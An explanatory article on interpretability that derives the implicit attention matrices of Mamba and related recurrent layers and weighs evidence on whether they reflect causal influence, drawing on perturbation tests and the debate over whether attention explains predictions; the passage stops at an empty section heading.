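# Do implicit attention maps show causal information flow in Mamba and other recurrent models?

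## How a recurrent layer becomes an attention matrix, and what the matrix might mean

Mamba is a neural network architecture for processing sequences such as text, audio or DNA. Gu and Dao (2023) presented it in *Mamba* as an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer relates the words of a text to one another through attention. For each position, it computes a weight for every earlier position, then takes a weighted sum. The weights form a square table, the attention matrix, which researchers often draw as a heat map to see which words a model uses. Mamba has no attention layer. It processes the sequence in order and keeps a fixed-size summary as it goes, so its ordinary computation doesn't produce an attention matrix.

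*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) rewrites Mamba's central computation as a weighted sum over earlier inputs and collects the weights into an implicit attention matrix, which it calls hidden attention. More recently, *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) computes these matrices for the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B. The technique also reaches beyond pure Mamba models, since large hybrid models now mix recurrent layers of this family with attention (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Mamba-3*). Whether the resulting maps show causal information flow, meaning which earlier words made the model produce its output, depends on how the weights are calculated and on what exactly a reader wants to know.

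### Tokens, channels and the hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each place in the list is called a channel. A layer takes the lists for all the tokens and returns a new list for each, and a model stacks many layers. Vision models do the same with patches of an image.

A recurrent layer works through the tokens one at a time. It keeps a hidden state, a small set of numbers, updates that state at each token, and computes its output from the updated state. In Mamba every channel has its own state of N numbers. For a single channel, write x_t for the channel's value at token t, h_t for the state and y_t for the output. The recurrence is:

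h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Ā_t is the decay, which shrinks the old state. B̄_t sets how the new value enters the state, and C_t sets how the output reads the state. Two of these come from simpler quantities:

Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A)

B̄_t = Δ_t B_t

A holds negative numbers that the model learns in training, and Δ_t, the step size, is always positive, so every decay falls between 0 and 1. A large step size erases more of the old state and writes the current token more strongly. A small one leaves the state nearly unchanged and adds little of the current token.

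*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) stresses that the model computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from each token. Only A stays the same for every text. B_t and C_t are linear functions of the token's list of numbers, and Δ_t is a linear function followed by softplus, a smooth curve that keeps it positive. Gu and Dao call this selection, so the three quantities are called "selection parameters". Older designs such as S4 kept all three constant and so treated every input alike. Gu and Dao compared the two kinds of layer in the same ungated network, on a test where the model must copy certain tokens scattered at random among filler. The S4 layer got 18.3% right, and the selective layer got 97.0%.

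The value x_t belongs to one channel, but the selection parameters depend on all of the token's channels, so a token can affect a channel in which its own value is zero.

The Mamba paper and its released code define B̄_t slightly differently, which affects the computed weights. The paper uses a formula called zero-order hold, while the code for Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 uses the simpler Δ_t B_t, as Lahoti and colleagues point out. With A = −1 and a step size of 1, the paper's formula gives 0.63 B_t and the code's gives B_t. At a step size of 0.1, the two nearly agree. Ali and colleagues use the code's version.

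### Unrolling three tokens

Take one channel with a state of a single number, set A to −1, and start from an empty state. Suppose three tokens produce these values:

| Token | x | Δ | B | C | Ā = exp(−Δ) | B̄ = ΔB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.1 | −4 | 3 | 0.90 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.7 |

The first token sets the state to 1.0 × 2 = 2. At the second, the state becomes 0.90 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2. At the third it becomes 0.50 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.6, and the output y_3 is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

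Now write the same calculation without the intermediate states, by substituting each state into the next:

y_3 = C_3 Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + C_3 Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2 + C_3 B̄_3 x_3

With the numbers put in, this is 0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 + 1.4 × 1, which again comes to 1.2. The output is a weighted sum of the three inputs, and the pattern holds for a sequence of any length. The weight of input j in output i is

α_ij = C_i (Ā_i … Ā_(j+1)) B̄_j

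for every j up to i, and zero for later tokens, which the layer has not yet read. When j equals i there are no decays in between and the weight is simply C_i B̄_i. The full matrix for the example is small enough to print:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| y_2 | 2.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| y_3 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

In each weight, B̄_j sets how strongly token j is written into the state, every later token up to i shrinks that contribution, and C_i reads out what remains at token i.

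*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), the paper that introduced Mamba-2, derived the same formula and proved that multiplying by the matrix is exactly equivalent to running the recurrence. Mamba-2's training algorithm uses both, applying the matrix form within short chunks of the sequence and the recurrence from one chunk to the next. The equivalence holds only if the selection parameters stay at the values they took on this input, a condition known as frozen coefficients. Those values depend on the input, so a different text produces a different matrix.

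In real layers, the state has more than one number, so the weight is a sum of N terms, one for each number in the state. In Mamba, each term can decay at its own rate. In Mamba-2, all the terms share the same decay, so the weight can be split into factors. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) separates out two of them. One is the product of B_j and C_i, which measures how well the content of token j matches the query from token i. The other is Δ_j, which sets how strongly token j is written to the state. The remaining factor is the decay between the two positions.

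### Where the likeness to attention ends

In a transformer, each token has a query, a key and a value. The layer scores every pair of positions by multiplying a query with a key, and the softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. We can reasonably call such a row a division of attention, because a larger share for one token leaves less for the rest.

The weights in a row of Mamba's matrix can be negative, because B_j and C_i can take either sign, and they need not sum to one, so they don't behave like shares. The rows in the example sum to 0.5, 1.5 and 1.9. When a weight is negative, the layer subtracts the token's value. Published heat maps tend to hide both properties. Ali and colleagues took absolute values of the Mamba matrices and rescaled them before drawing them next to transformer maps, so −0.4 and +0.4 look identical.

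The missing normalisation also changes what a large weight means. In *Demystify Mamba in Vision*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an image classifier with linear attention, which omits softmax but still divides each row by its sum. Removing that division cut accuracy from 77.6% to 72.4%. They attribute the drop to tokens with large values, which get a large query, key and value all at once and end up dominating the others. Consistent with this, they found that the tokens' vectors varied more in size without the division. Mamba also computes B and C linearly from the token, so a high weight in Mamba may partly reflect the size of the token's values. However, the experiment did not involve Mamba itself, and Mamba's blocks contain other normalisation steps.

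A transformer layer has one matrix per attention head, often a handful or a few dozen in total, whereas a Mamba layer has one per channel, each a sum of N inner matrices. In the two small vision models that Ali and colleagues compare, the transformer has 3 heads per layer and the Mamba model has 384 channels. That is too many maps to inspect individually, so a published Mamba map is usually an average over channels, in which positive and negative weights can cancel. Mamba-2 reduces the problem because all the channels in a head, typically 64 or 128, share a single matrix.

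The difference that bears most directly on causal readings is that in Mamba, the weight from token j to token i also depends on the tokens between them. Since every decay is an exponential, the decays between j and i multiply to exp(A(Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_i)), and each token on the way adds its own step size to that sum. In the example, raising Δ_2 from 0.1 to 2.3 lowers α_31 from 0.9 to 0.1, although tokens 1 and 3 are unchanged. In softmax attention, a third token can take a share of the row and so lower all the other weights by the same factor, but it cannot change the ratio between two of them, as it can in Mamba.

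In practice, the rate at which weights fade varies with depth. In a vision model fitted with a Mamba-style decay, Han and colleagues measured average decay factors of about 0.2 in the shallow layers and 0.6 to 0.8 in deeper layers. At a factor of 0.2, less than 1% of a token's contribution remains after three steps.

Even so, the matrices can show patterns familiar from transformers, such as the attention sink, a model's tendency to put heavy weight on the first token regardless of what it is. Dao and Gu mention sinks as a problem that researchers had traced to softmax, and list dropping softmax as a possible remedy. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* nonetheless reports a sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B that grows stronger with depth. The measure had to be adapted from transformers because Mamba has one matrix per channel, so the sizes of the effect in the two kinds of model may not be directly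 comparable.

### The rest of the Mamba block

A Mamba model repeats a unit called a block, and the recurrence is only one part of it. By Gu and Dao's count, most of a block's parameters are in its linear projections. A token's list of numbers passes through the following steps in each block.

1. A linear projection expands the list and sends it down two branches.
2. On the main branch, a short convolution blends each token with a few tokens just before it.
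3. An activation function, SiLU, bends the result. SiLU multiplies a number by a value between 0 and 1 that rises with the number itself, so it passes large positive inputs almost whole and nearly silences large negative ones.
4. The recurrence runs on what comes out. This is the part that the matrix α describes.
5. The second branch applies its own projection and SiLU to the current token. The result is the gate, and it multiplies the output of the recurrence channel by channel.
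6. An output projection mixes the channels together.
7. A residual connection adds the block's original input back in. Normalisation steps sit between blocks.

The matrix covers only step 4, which affects how to read its rows and columns. Column j refers to the recurrence's input at position j, which the convolution has already mixed with some of the preceding tokens. The model computes Δ_j, B_j and C_j from that same mixed input. Row i describes the recurrence's output before gating, so a weight of 1.4 in a channel whose gate is near zero has almost no effect on the block's output. The output projection then combines channels that had separate matrices, and the residual connection carries the token at position i around the recurrence.

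The formula for α also omits a direct term that the code adds to each output. This term, which Han and colleagues call a shortcut, is a learned constant times x_i. It links each position only to itself, so it could be added to the diagonal of the matrix without changing the other entries.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which reviews explanation methods for Mamba, repeats an existing diagnosis that the difficulties lie in the SiLU function, the selective recurrence and the gate. α does not include the SiLU function or the gate, but Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, build a larger matrix that includes both, along with the convolution.

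### Griffin and RWKV

The same unrolling works for other recurrent layers, and Wolf and colleagues apply it to several, including Griffin and RWKV. Griffin (De, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is a Google DeepMind language model that alternates recurrent blocks with attention over a limited window. Its recurrent layer outputs the state directly, so nothing corresponds to C. The layer has a decay a_t and an input gate u_t, both computed from the current token without using the previous state. De and colleagues chose this for speed, but it also keeps the unrolling simple, because the tokens alone determine every coefficient. In an older design such as the LSTM, the gates also depend on the layer's own previous output.

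RWKV (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) is closer to a transformer. Its central operation is a true weighted average, in which a token's weight depends on its key k_j and decays with distance at a rate w learned for each channel.

| Layer | Weight of an earlier token j in output i | Sign | Sum of a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | exp(q_i·k_j / √d), divided by the row's total | positive | 1 |
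| RWKV | exp(k_j − (i − 1 − j)w), divided by the row's total | positive | 1 |
| Griffin | (a_i … a_(j+1)) √(1 − a_j²) u_j | never negative | not fixed |
| Mamba | C_i (Ā_i … Ā_(j+1)) B̄_j | either | not fixed |

The label "implicit attention" thus covers different kinds of matrices. The weights in an RWKV row can be read as shares, and the tokens between j and i affect a weight only through the row's total, as in a transformer. In Griffin, as in Mamba, each token in between multiplies the weight by its own decay. The RWKV and Griffin blocks also surround the recurrence with a gate and some mixing of neighbouring tokens, so the remarks about what lies outside Mamba's matrix apply to them with small changes.

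The newer Mamba-3, by Lahoti and colleagues, complicates the weights further. Each token enters the state twice, once at its own step and once at the next, with a strength that depends partly on the next token. Unrolling still gives a matrix, but the weight of token j now involves the next token's coefficients even before any decay.

### Four things "influence" could mean

Ali and colleagues say that the entry in row i and column j "captures how x_j influences y_i". That phrase can mean several things, and much of the disagreement over these maps comes from switching between the meanings. The second token's influence on the third output in the example is enough to show how they differ.

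The layer multiplies whatever value is at position 2 by the weight α_32 = −0.4 when it computes the output at position 3. This weight has the smallest absolute value in its row.

Token 2's contribution to y_3 is α_32 x_2 = −0.4 × 5 = −2.0, the largest in size of the three contributions (1.8, −2.0 and 1.4). Token 2 would therefore rank last in a heat map of weights and first in a heat map of contributions, for the same input and layer. Unlike the weights, the contributions add up exactly to y_3.

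Local sensitivity, ∂y_3/∂x_2, is the rate at which the output y_3 changes with x_2. It would equal the weight if the weights were fixed, but they generally change with x_2 because the model computes them from the tokens. If raising x_2 by one unit also raises Δ_2 by 0.02 and leaves the other selection parameters unchanged, the sensitivity is about −0.8, twice the weight.

Finally, the counterfactual effect is the change in the output when another token replaces token 2 and the layer recomputes everything that depends on it. Suppose the replacement has a value of 0 in this channel and a step size of 2.3. Then y_3 rises from 1.2 to 1.6. Removing token 2's contribution of −2.0 would by itself have raised y_3 to 3.2, but the larger step size also erases most of what token 1 had written to the state. A different replacement would give a different result, so a token's counterfactual effect is always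 relative to some alternative. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, use this idea in a method for VMamba, a vision version of Mamba, that scores each input against a chosen reference. They write that attribution in such models is hard partly because selection is coupled with how the state is carried forward.

All four quantities concern one channel of one layer. In a deep model, x_2 is the output of the earlier layers at position 2, not the second word itself, and it includes information from the first word. Replacing the second word changes the inputs to every layer above, at that position and all later ones.

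The distinctions would hardly matter inside an S4 layer. Because its coefficients are constant, the sensitivity equals the weight, and the effect of replacing a value is the weight times the change in the value, so the matrix is enough to answer all four questions. Selection makes the coefficients depend on the input, so this no longer holds. That dependence also makes the matrix resemble attention, since Wolf and colleagues count a layer as an attention model only if its mixing weights depend on the input.

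## The case that the matrix shows what each token contributes

When Mamba reads a text, it computes one particular set of coefficients, and with those coefficients every output is a sum in which each earlier token has its own term. Defenders of implicit attention maps can accept that a different text would have produced a different matrix, because their claim is about the text the model read. Ali and colleagues made this case first and tested it on image classifiers and language models. Later methods of this kind use each token's contribution to the sum rather than its weight in the matrix.

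### An exact sum for the text at hand

With its coefficients frozen, the unrolled sum reproduces the layer's output without approximation. For this reason, Ali and colleagues read each matrix entry as the influence of one token on one output. Many other methods for explaining neural networks rely on approximations. A gradient, for example, describes only how the output responds to a very small change.

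Ali and colleagues also argue that if researchers can study transformers through attention maps, they can study Mamba through implicit ones with the same tools. A transformer's attention weights also depend on the input, and the layer uses them in the same kind of weighted sum. C_i corresponds to the query and Δ_j B_j to the key. The decay between the two positions has no counterpart in a transformer, and Ali and colleagues suggest that it may help Mamba use long unbroken stretches of context. Mamba's implicit attention has no softmax, but they point out that several attention models have dropped or replaced theirs and performed about as well.

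A theorem in the same paper supports the comparison. Under simplifying assumptions, one Mamba channel can compute anything that one attention head without softmax can. It only has to keep every decay at 1, which reduces the weight to C_i B_j, a query times a key. The reverse does not hold. The counterexample is a running count of consecutive ones in a string of zeros and ones, which starts again after each zero. One Mamba channel can keep this count, and one attention head working on single numbers cannot. (The published proof keeps the decay at 1 here as well, which would never reset the count, but a decay equal to the current digit repairs it.)

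The exact sum supports a claim about contributions better than a claim about weights, because it fixes each term but not how to split the term into a weight and a value. In the three-token example, token 2 contributed −0.4 × 5 = −2.0 to the third output. That weight includes the token's step size of 0.1. If the step size is counted as part of the value instead, the same contribution becomes −4 × 0.5. Regrouping all three tokens this way changes the weights from 0.9, −0.4 and 1.4 to 0.9, −4 and 2. Token 2 goes from the smallest weight in magnitude to the largest, while every contribution stays the same. Softmax rules out this regrouping in a transformer, because each row must sum to one. The early tests nevertheless used maps of weights.

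### Tests on images

Ali and colleagues compared Vision Mamba, an image classifier that scans the patches of a picture in both directions, with DeiT, a vision transformer of similar size. Both models add an extra "class token" to the patches and read the classification from it, so the matrix row for that token gives one score per patch. The researchers turned these rows into three kinds of map:

- Raw attention averages the weights over channels and layers.
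- Attention rollout multiplies the matrices of successive layers.
- Attribution multiplies the averaged weights by a gradient for the predicted class, taken at the block's output so that it takes in the gate, and keeps only the positive products.

In the perturbation test, they blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the classifier's accuracy, summarised as the area under the curve. If a map ranks the pixels well, accuracy should fall sharply when the most relevant pixels are blacked out first and stay high when the least relevant are blacked out first. Wolf and colleagues later ran the same tests with their larger, whole-block matrix.

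| Map | Model and matrix | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Gap | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | DeiT | 20.7 | 40.8 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Raw attention | Mamba, recurrence only | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 | 45.1 |
| Raw attention | Mamba, whole block | 13.3 | 47.7 | 34.4 | 47.3 |
| Rollout | DeiT | 20.6 | 43.5 | 22.9 | 47.9 |
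| Rollout | Mamba, recurrence only | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |
| Rollout | Mamba, whole block | 12.8 | 50.0 | 37.2 | 58.5 |
| Attribution | DeiT | 15.4 | 48.1 | 32.7 | 60.6 |
| Attribution | Mamba, recurrence only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 | 54.2 |
| Attribution | Mamba, whole block | 11.4 | 51.3 | 40.0 | 62.5 |

All figures are percentages, and the gaps come from the unrounded areas.

Mamba's recurrence-only maps do well when the most relevant pixels are removed first and badly when the least relevant are. Ali and colleagues suspect this is because the model is more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower both areas whatever the map. The gap between the two areas partly corrects for this, since a random ranking would give the same area in both directions and so a gap of about zero. By that measure, every map in the table carries information about what the classifier uses. The recurrence-only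 matrix roughly matches DeiT under rollout and falls behind it on the other two maps.

Comparing two matrices for the same network avoids the problem that networks differ in sensitivity. For raw attention, the whole-block matrix doubles the gap, from 16.8 to 34.4. This supports the idea that a matrix built from the model's own computation can rank its inputs, and it means that the recurrence alone misses much of what matters.

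The last column of the table instead compares the highlighted region with outlines of the object drawn by people. The score is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. A classifier might recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and a map that correctly highlighted the water would score lower. The score therefore measures how plausible a map looks more than its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model computed. It does show which parts of the block affect the map. When Wolf and colleagues left the gate out of their attribution map, the overlap fell from 62.5% to 55.8%, and without the convolution it fell to 50.6%. Leaving out everything except the recurrence gave 53.2%, slightly better than leaving out the convolution alone, so the parts evidently interact.

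The attribution maps score best when they discard negative products. The exact sum includes those products, so the best-scoring map omits part of what went into the output. When Ali and colleagues kept the negative products, the overlap dropped from 54.2% to 48.7%, and results on a similar test of a language model also got worse.

### Tests on language models

Two tests apply the same idea to text. The activation test starts from placeholder tokens and restores the real ones, most relevant first, measuring how quickly the right answer becomes likely. The pruning test replaces the least relevant tokens first and measures how far the output drifts. On IMDb film reviews, the attribution maps of a small Mamba model did about as well as those of BERT, an older transformer.

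Ali and colleagues then tested larger models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Mamba with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.915 for activation (higher is better) and 1.765 for pruning (lower is better). Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same data, scored 0.909 and 1.832. The results were even closer for models about twice that size. The whole-block matrix of Wolf and colleagues improved both scores in the same Mamba models, reaching 0.934 and 1.588 in the smaller one. The gains are smaller than on images, perhaps because activation scores above 0.9 leave little room for improvement.

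These tests are stronger evidence than a resemblance between heat maps, because they change the input and run the model again. But a map can score well on them by ordering many tokens well, even if it gets the size of each effect wrong. The attribution maps also contain a gradient, so their success can't be credited to the matrix alone. Raw attention and rollout use no gradient and so give cleaner evidence about the matrix, but the researchers report results for these two methods only on images.

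They also used the maps with AMPLIFY, a technique that picks out important words in worked examples and adds them to a model's prompt as hints. On Snarks, a test of recognising sarcasm, hints from the recurrence-only attribution raised the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba from 44.5% to 53.1%, and hints from the whole-block version raised it to 56.2%. The comparison does not include hints made from randomly chosen words, so it is hard to know how much of the gain depends on choosing the right ones.

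### From weights to contributions

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) goes beyond the matrix entries to compute each token's full contribution. It multiplies the weights by the values, then applies the gate and the output projection. This gives a vector for each pair of tokens, with one entry per channel of the block's output, and the vector's norm can serve as a single score. For a standard Mamba, the split between tokens is approximate because SiLU, which is nonlinear, acts on a mixture of neighbouring tokens.

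They tested the method on a copying task, where the model has to reproduce a string and the researcher knows which source token each copied token should come from. They measured average precision, which reaches 1 when the true sources always rank above the rest. In Mamba-2, implicit attention maps achieved 0.49, while the contribution scores achieved 0.86. In the original Mamba the improvement was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.41, or to 0.47 with another way of condensing the list. The same test included a rival method, MambaLRP, which achieved 0.22. MambaLRP passes the prediction's score backward through the layers under rules meant to keep the total constant.

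So contributions identify the source token much better than weights do, at least in Mamba-2. The test assumes that a model which copies correctly takes the information from the source token's own position. But a convolution could first move the information a position or two later, and if the layer takes it from there, an accurate map would score lower.

### An exact sum inside a video classifier

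*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty with SiLU by starting the sum later in the block, from the values that enter the recurrence after the convolution and activation. The paper uses this method, also called READ, to explain VideoMamba, which classifies short clips. VideoMamba cuts each frame into patches, adds a class token at the start, and scans the sequence in both directions. The backward scan reaches the class token last, after the state has gathered information from the whole clip. The classifier uses the output at that position.

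With the coefficients frozen, the state there is exactly the sum of one term per position:

q_s = (Ā_last … Ā_(s+1)) B̄_s u_s

Here u_s is the value that enters the recurrence at position s, and the decays are those from position s + 1 to the class token. Multiplying q_s by the class token's C gives the entry for position s in the class-token row of the implicit attention matrix, multiplied by the input at position s. READ computes only this row. The full matrices would be impractical, since for a 16-frame clip, which has 3,137 tokens, they would take up 1.3 terabytes across the whole model.

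To convert contributions to the state into contributions to the class "playing tennis", READ passes each term through the gate and the output projection and measures how far the result points in the direction that raises the class score. That direction has to account for the model's final normalisation, which discards the overall length of the vector it receives. A token that only makes the vector longer leaves the class score unchanged, so its contribution should be zero. READ then adds up the results from all the blocks as if later blocks passed earlier results on unchanged. This makes the final score a first-order estimate, although the sum inside each block is exact.

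The method then adjusts the map by spreading credit over the patches that the convolution had mixed, keeping only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block, and lowering the score of patches on which blocks or channels disagree. These adjustments apparently do not account for most of the map's faithfulness. On Kinetics-400, a set of clips of human actions, they raised the faithfulness score from 0.128 to 0.144 for ranking frames and from 0.426 to 0.433 for ranking patches. On Something-Something V2, a set of clips of people handling objects, the unadjusted map ranked frames better than the adjusted one, scoring 0.174 against 0.154.

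The faithfulness score combines two curves. One tracks the class probability as the highest-ranked parts of a clip appear on a blank background, the other as the same parts disappear from the full clip. The score is the area under the first minus the area under the second, so higher is better, and random rankings came out slightly below zero. The third dataset, COIN, consists of instructional videos. For the middle-sized VideoMamba, the results were as follows, with READ's score first and MambaLRP's second:

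| What the map ranks | Something-Something V2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | 0.154 / 0.184 | 0.144 / 0.139 | 0.298 / 0.253 |
| Patches within each frame | 0.364 / 0.451 | 0.433 / 0.536 | 0.467 / 0.564 |
| All patches in the clip | 0.390 / 0.474 | 0.452 / 0.547 | 0.547 / 0.610 |

READ wins only at ranking frames, and only on two of the three datasets. On those two, it wins with the two larger versions of VideoMamba but loses with the smallest. MambaLRP wins at ranking all the patches of a clip for every dataset and model size, so READ's exact sum within each block has not produced the most faithful map overall. Trędowicz and colleagues reasonably call READ competitive, since throughout the table it beats the two standard gradient-based methods they tested. It also needs no backward pass and very little memory.

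READ does better at finding when something happens. COIN marks the start and end of each step in a procedure, and Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring frame fell inside the marked step. It did in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on model size, against 47% to 50% for MambaLRP. For random scores, the figure was 44% to 52%, so READ has a modest lead over chance and MambaLRP has no consistent lead. READ also placed about 60% of its positive score inside the step, compared with 55% to 57% for MambaLRP and 50% by chance. As with the outlines of objects, this test compares the map with human labels, and the classifier may well use frames outside the marked step.

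MambaLRP and READ each did better on one measure of spatial localisation. On Something-Something V2 with the middle-sized model, the highest-scoring patch fell inside a box marking a hand or object in 90% of frames for MambaLRP and 81% for READ. READ put more of its total positive score inside the boxes, 86% against 81% for MambaLRP.

### The first-frame problem

VideoMamba's backward scan runs from the last frame to the first, so the first frame enters the state just before the class token and its contribution has the least time to fade. A method can therefore favour the first frame regardless of its content. Ali and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in still images, where, on average, patches close to the class token in the sequence influenced it more.

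On Kinetics-400, again for the middle-sized model, the first frame got the highest score in 67.0% of clips under MambaLRP and 28.0% under READ, compared with 6.2% expected by chance. On the other two datasets, only READ stayed close to chance. Trędowicz and colleagues also fed the models 40 clips of pure noise, in which position is the only systematic difference between frames. In the Something-Something V2 model, MambaLRP's scores still fell strongly from the first frame to the last, with a correlation of −0.72, while READ's showed almost no trend, at +0.07. In the Kinetics-400 model, both methods favoured early frames, READ less so.

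It is less clear that a lower number is always better. If the first frame fades least, more of it reaches the class token, and a literal account of contributions ought to include that. READ deliberately removes part of this effect by dividing each frame's score by the square root of a measure of how much could reach the class token from that position, whatever the frame contained. The result is closer to a measure of which frames had distinctive content for the class than to a record of what entered the sum. The faithfulness test does not decide between the two accounts, because on Kinetics-400 the methods score almost the same for ranking frames (0.144 and 0.139) despite disagreeing sharply about the first frame.

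### What the authors claim about causes

The word "causal" can mislead in this literature. When Ali and colleagues call Mamba's layer a variant of causal attention, they mean only that each position depends on earlier positions, not later ones. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), which uses a Vision Mamba model to study how proteins dock, repeats the phrase and credits the matrices with "finer-grained tracking of token-to-token influence". Neither phrase implies a prediction about what would happen if a token were different.

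Ali and colleagues say they aim to show that Mamba's maps are as useful for explanation as a transformer's. They warn against using their scores to call one model more explainable than another, and they acknowledge the well-known objection that attention is not explanation. Wolf and colleagues make the same concession, but they claim that their matrix "better reflects the model's behavior" than the recurrence-only version. Tests comparing the two matrices within the same network support this claim.

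Trędowicz and colleagues sometimes use stronger language, such as saying that tokens "drive a prediction", but their technical claim is narrow. The sum is exact within a block once the coefficients are fixed, the class score is an estimate, and they have tested the method only on VideoMamba classifiers that read from a class token. They also swapped gates and selection parameters between clips, but they present this as a check on how READ treats the gate, not as a finding about Mamba in general. Within the recurrence, READ credits a frame for the values it adds to the state. If that frame also sets a large step size that erases most of what the scan had stored, READ lowers the scores of the earlier frames but does not attribute the erasure to the frame that caused it.

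## The case that attention weights are not explanations, and how far it applies to Mamba

Ali and colleagues defend Mamba's maps partly by arguing that if attention weights are good enough for studying transformers, implicit weights should be good enough for studying Mamba. But researchers were already disputing what attention weights explain in 2019. Most of that dispute concerned older models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. Some of the objections depend on that design, while others apply to almost any weighted sum.

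### Comparing weights with gradients and deletions

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the habit of treating the words with the largest attention weights as the reason for a model's answer. They argued that if the weights explained the answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

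"Attention is not Explanation" mainly tested a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. An attention layer gives the hidden states positive weights that sum to one, and a final layer makes a prediction from the weighted sum. For comparison, the paper also tested a convolutional model and an "averaging" model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, but it did not test a transformer.

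They compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient measures how the prediction responds to a small change in a word, and they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction when they delete the word and rerun the model, so the attention weights change too. The table gives average rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between these measures and the weights, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Entries with two figures give one for each class.

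| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

For the BiLSTM, the correlations are modest at best and close to zero on the sports posts. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth about importance, and they acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise. However, on all but one task, the two measures agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the attention weights, which suggests that noise is not the only problem.

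The averaging model did far better. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM did worse because each of its hidden states can carry information from every word in the text, while the heat map assigns that state's weight to the word at its position. The structure of their classifiers supports this explanation. With the weights fixed, a small change in a hidden state affects the prediction in exact proportion to that state's weight. Any disagreement between weights and gradients must therefore arise earlier, between the words and the hidden states.

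### Swapping in different weights

Jain and Wallace then replaced the weights and left everything else unchanged. In one negative film review, the model's largest weight was on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction was effectively the same.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested in two ways whether changing a model's attention weights changes its prediction. The first test shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. The typical change in the prediction was often small, even when one word had held much of the weight. The second test searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, it found weights almost as different as two sets of weights can be. The clearest exception was diabetes. When the model predicted that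 a patient had the disease, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, perhaps because a few words in the record are enough to establish the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model, which computes them from its hidden states using components trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had found alternative attention weights for individual texts, but not a model that would produce them. Another explanation can also exist without making the original one false. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the classifier combines 179 weighted terms into a single score, and many different weightings will give the same score.

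They supported the reply with experiments on the same LSTM design, using only the two-class tasks. Giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. If a model hardly needs its attention layer, we learn little about attention in general by showing that the weights can change. Retraining the same model from different random starting points also changed the weights, and the change was considerable for patients without diabetes.

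Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. On IMDb, one model's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while its attention weights differed by 0.405, where the maximum possible is about 0.69. So a single trained model can produce alternative weights for a whole dataset, although the text-by-text search made this look easier than it is.

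To test whether the alternative weights were as good as the originals, they imposed each set on a simpler network that processes every word in isolation. The table shows that network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
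| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on the anaemia dataset, where the two tie, the original weights are clearly more useful than the alternatives. They evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show why the LSTM made a particular prediction, because a good list of important words could help another network without reflecting how the LSTM used them. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternatives should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention weights.

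### Setting weights to zero

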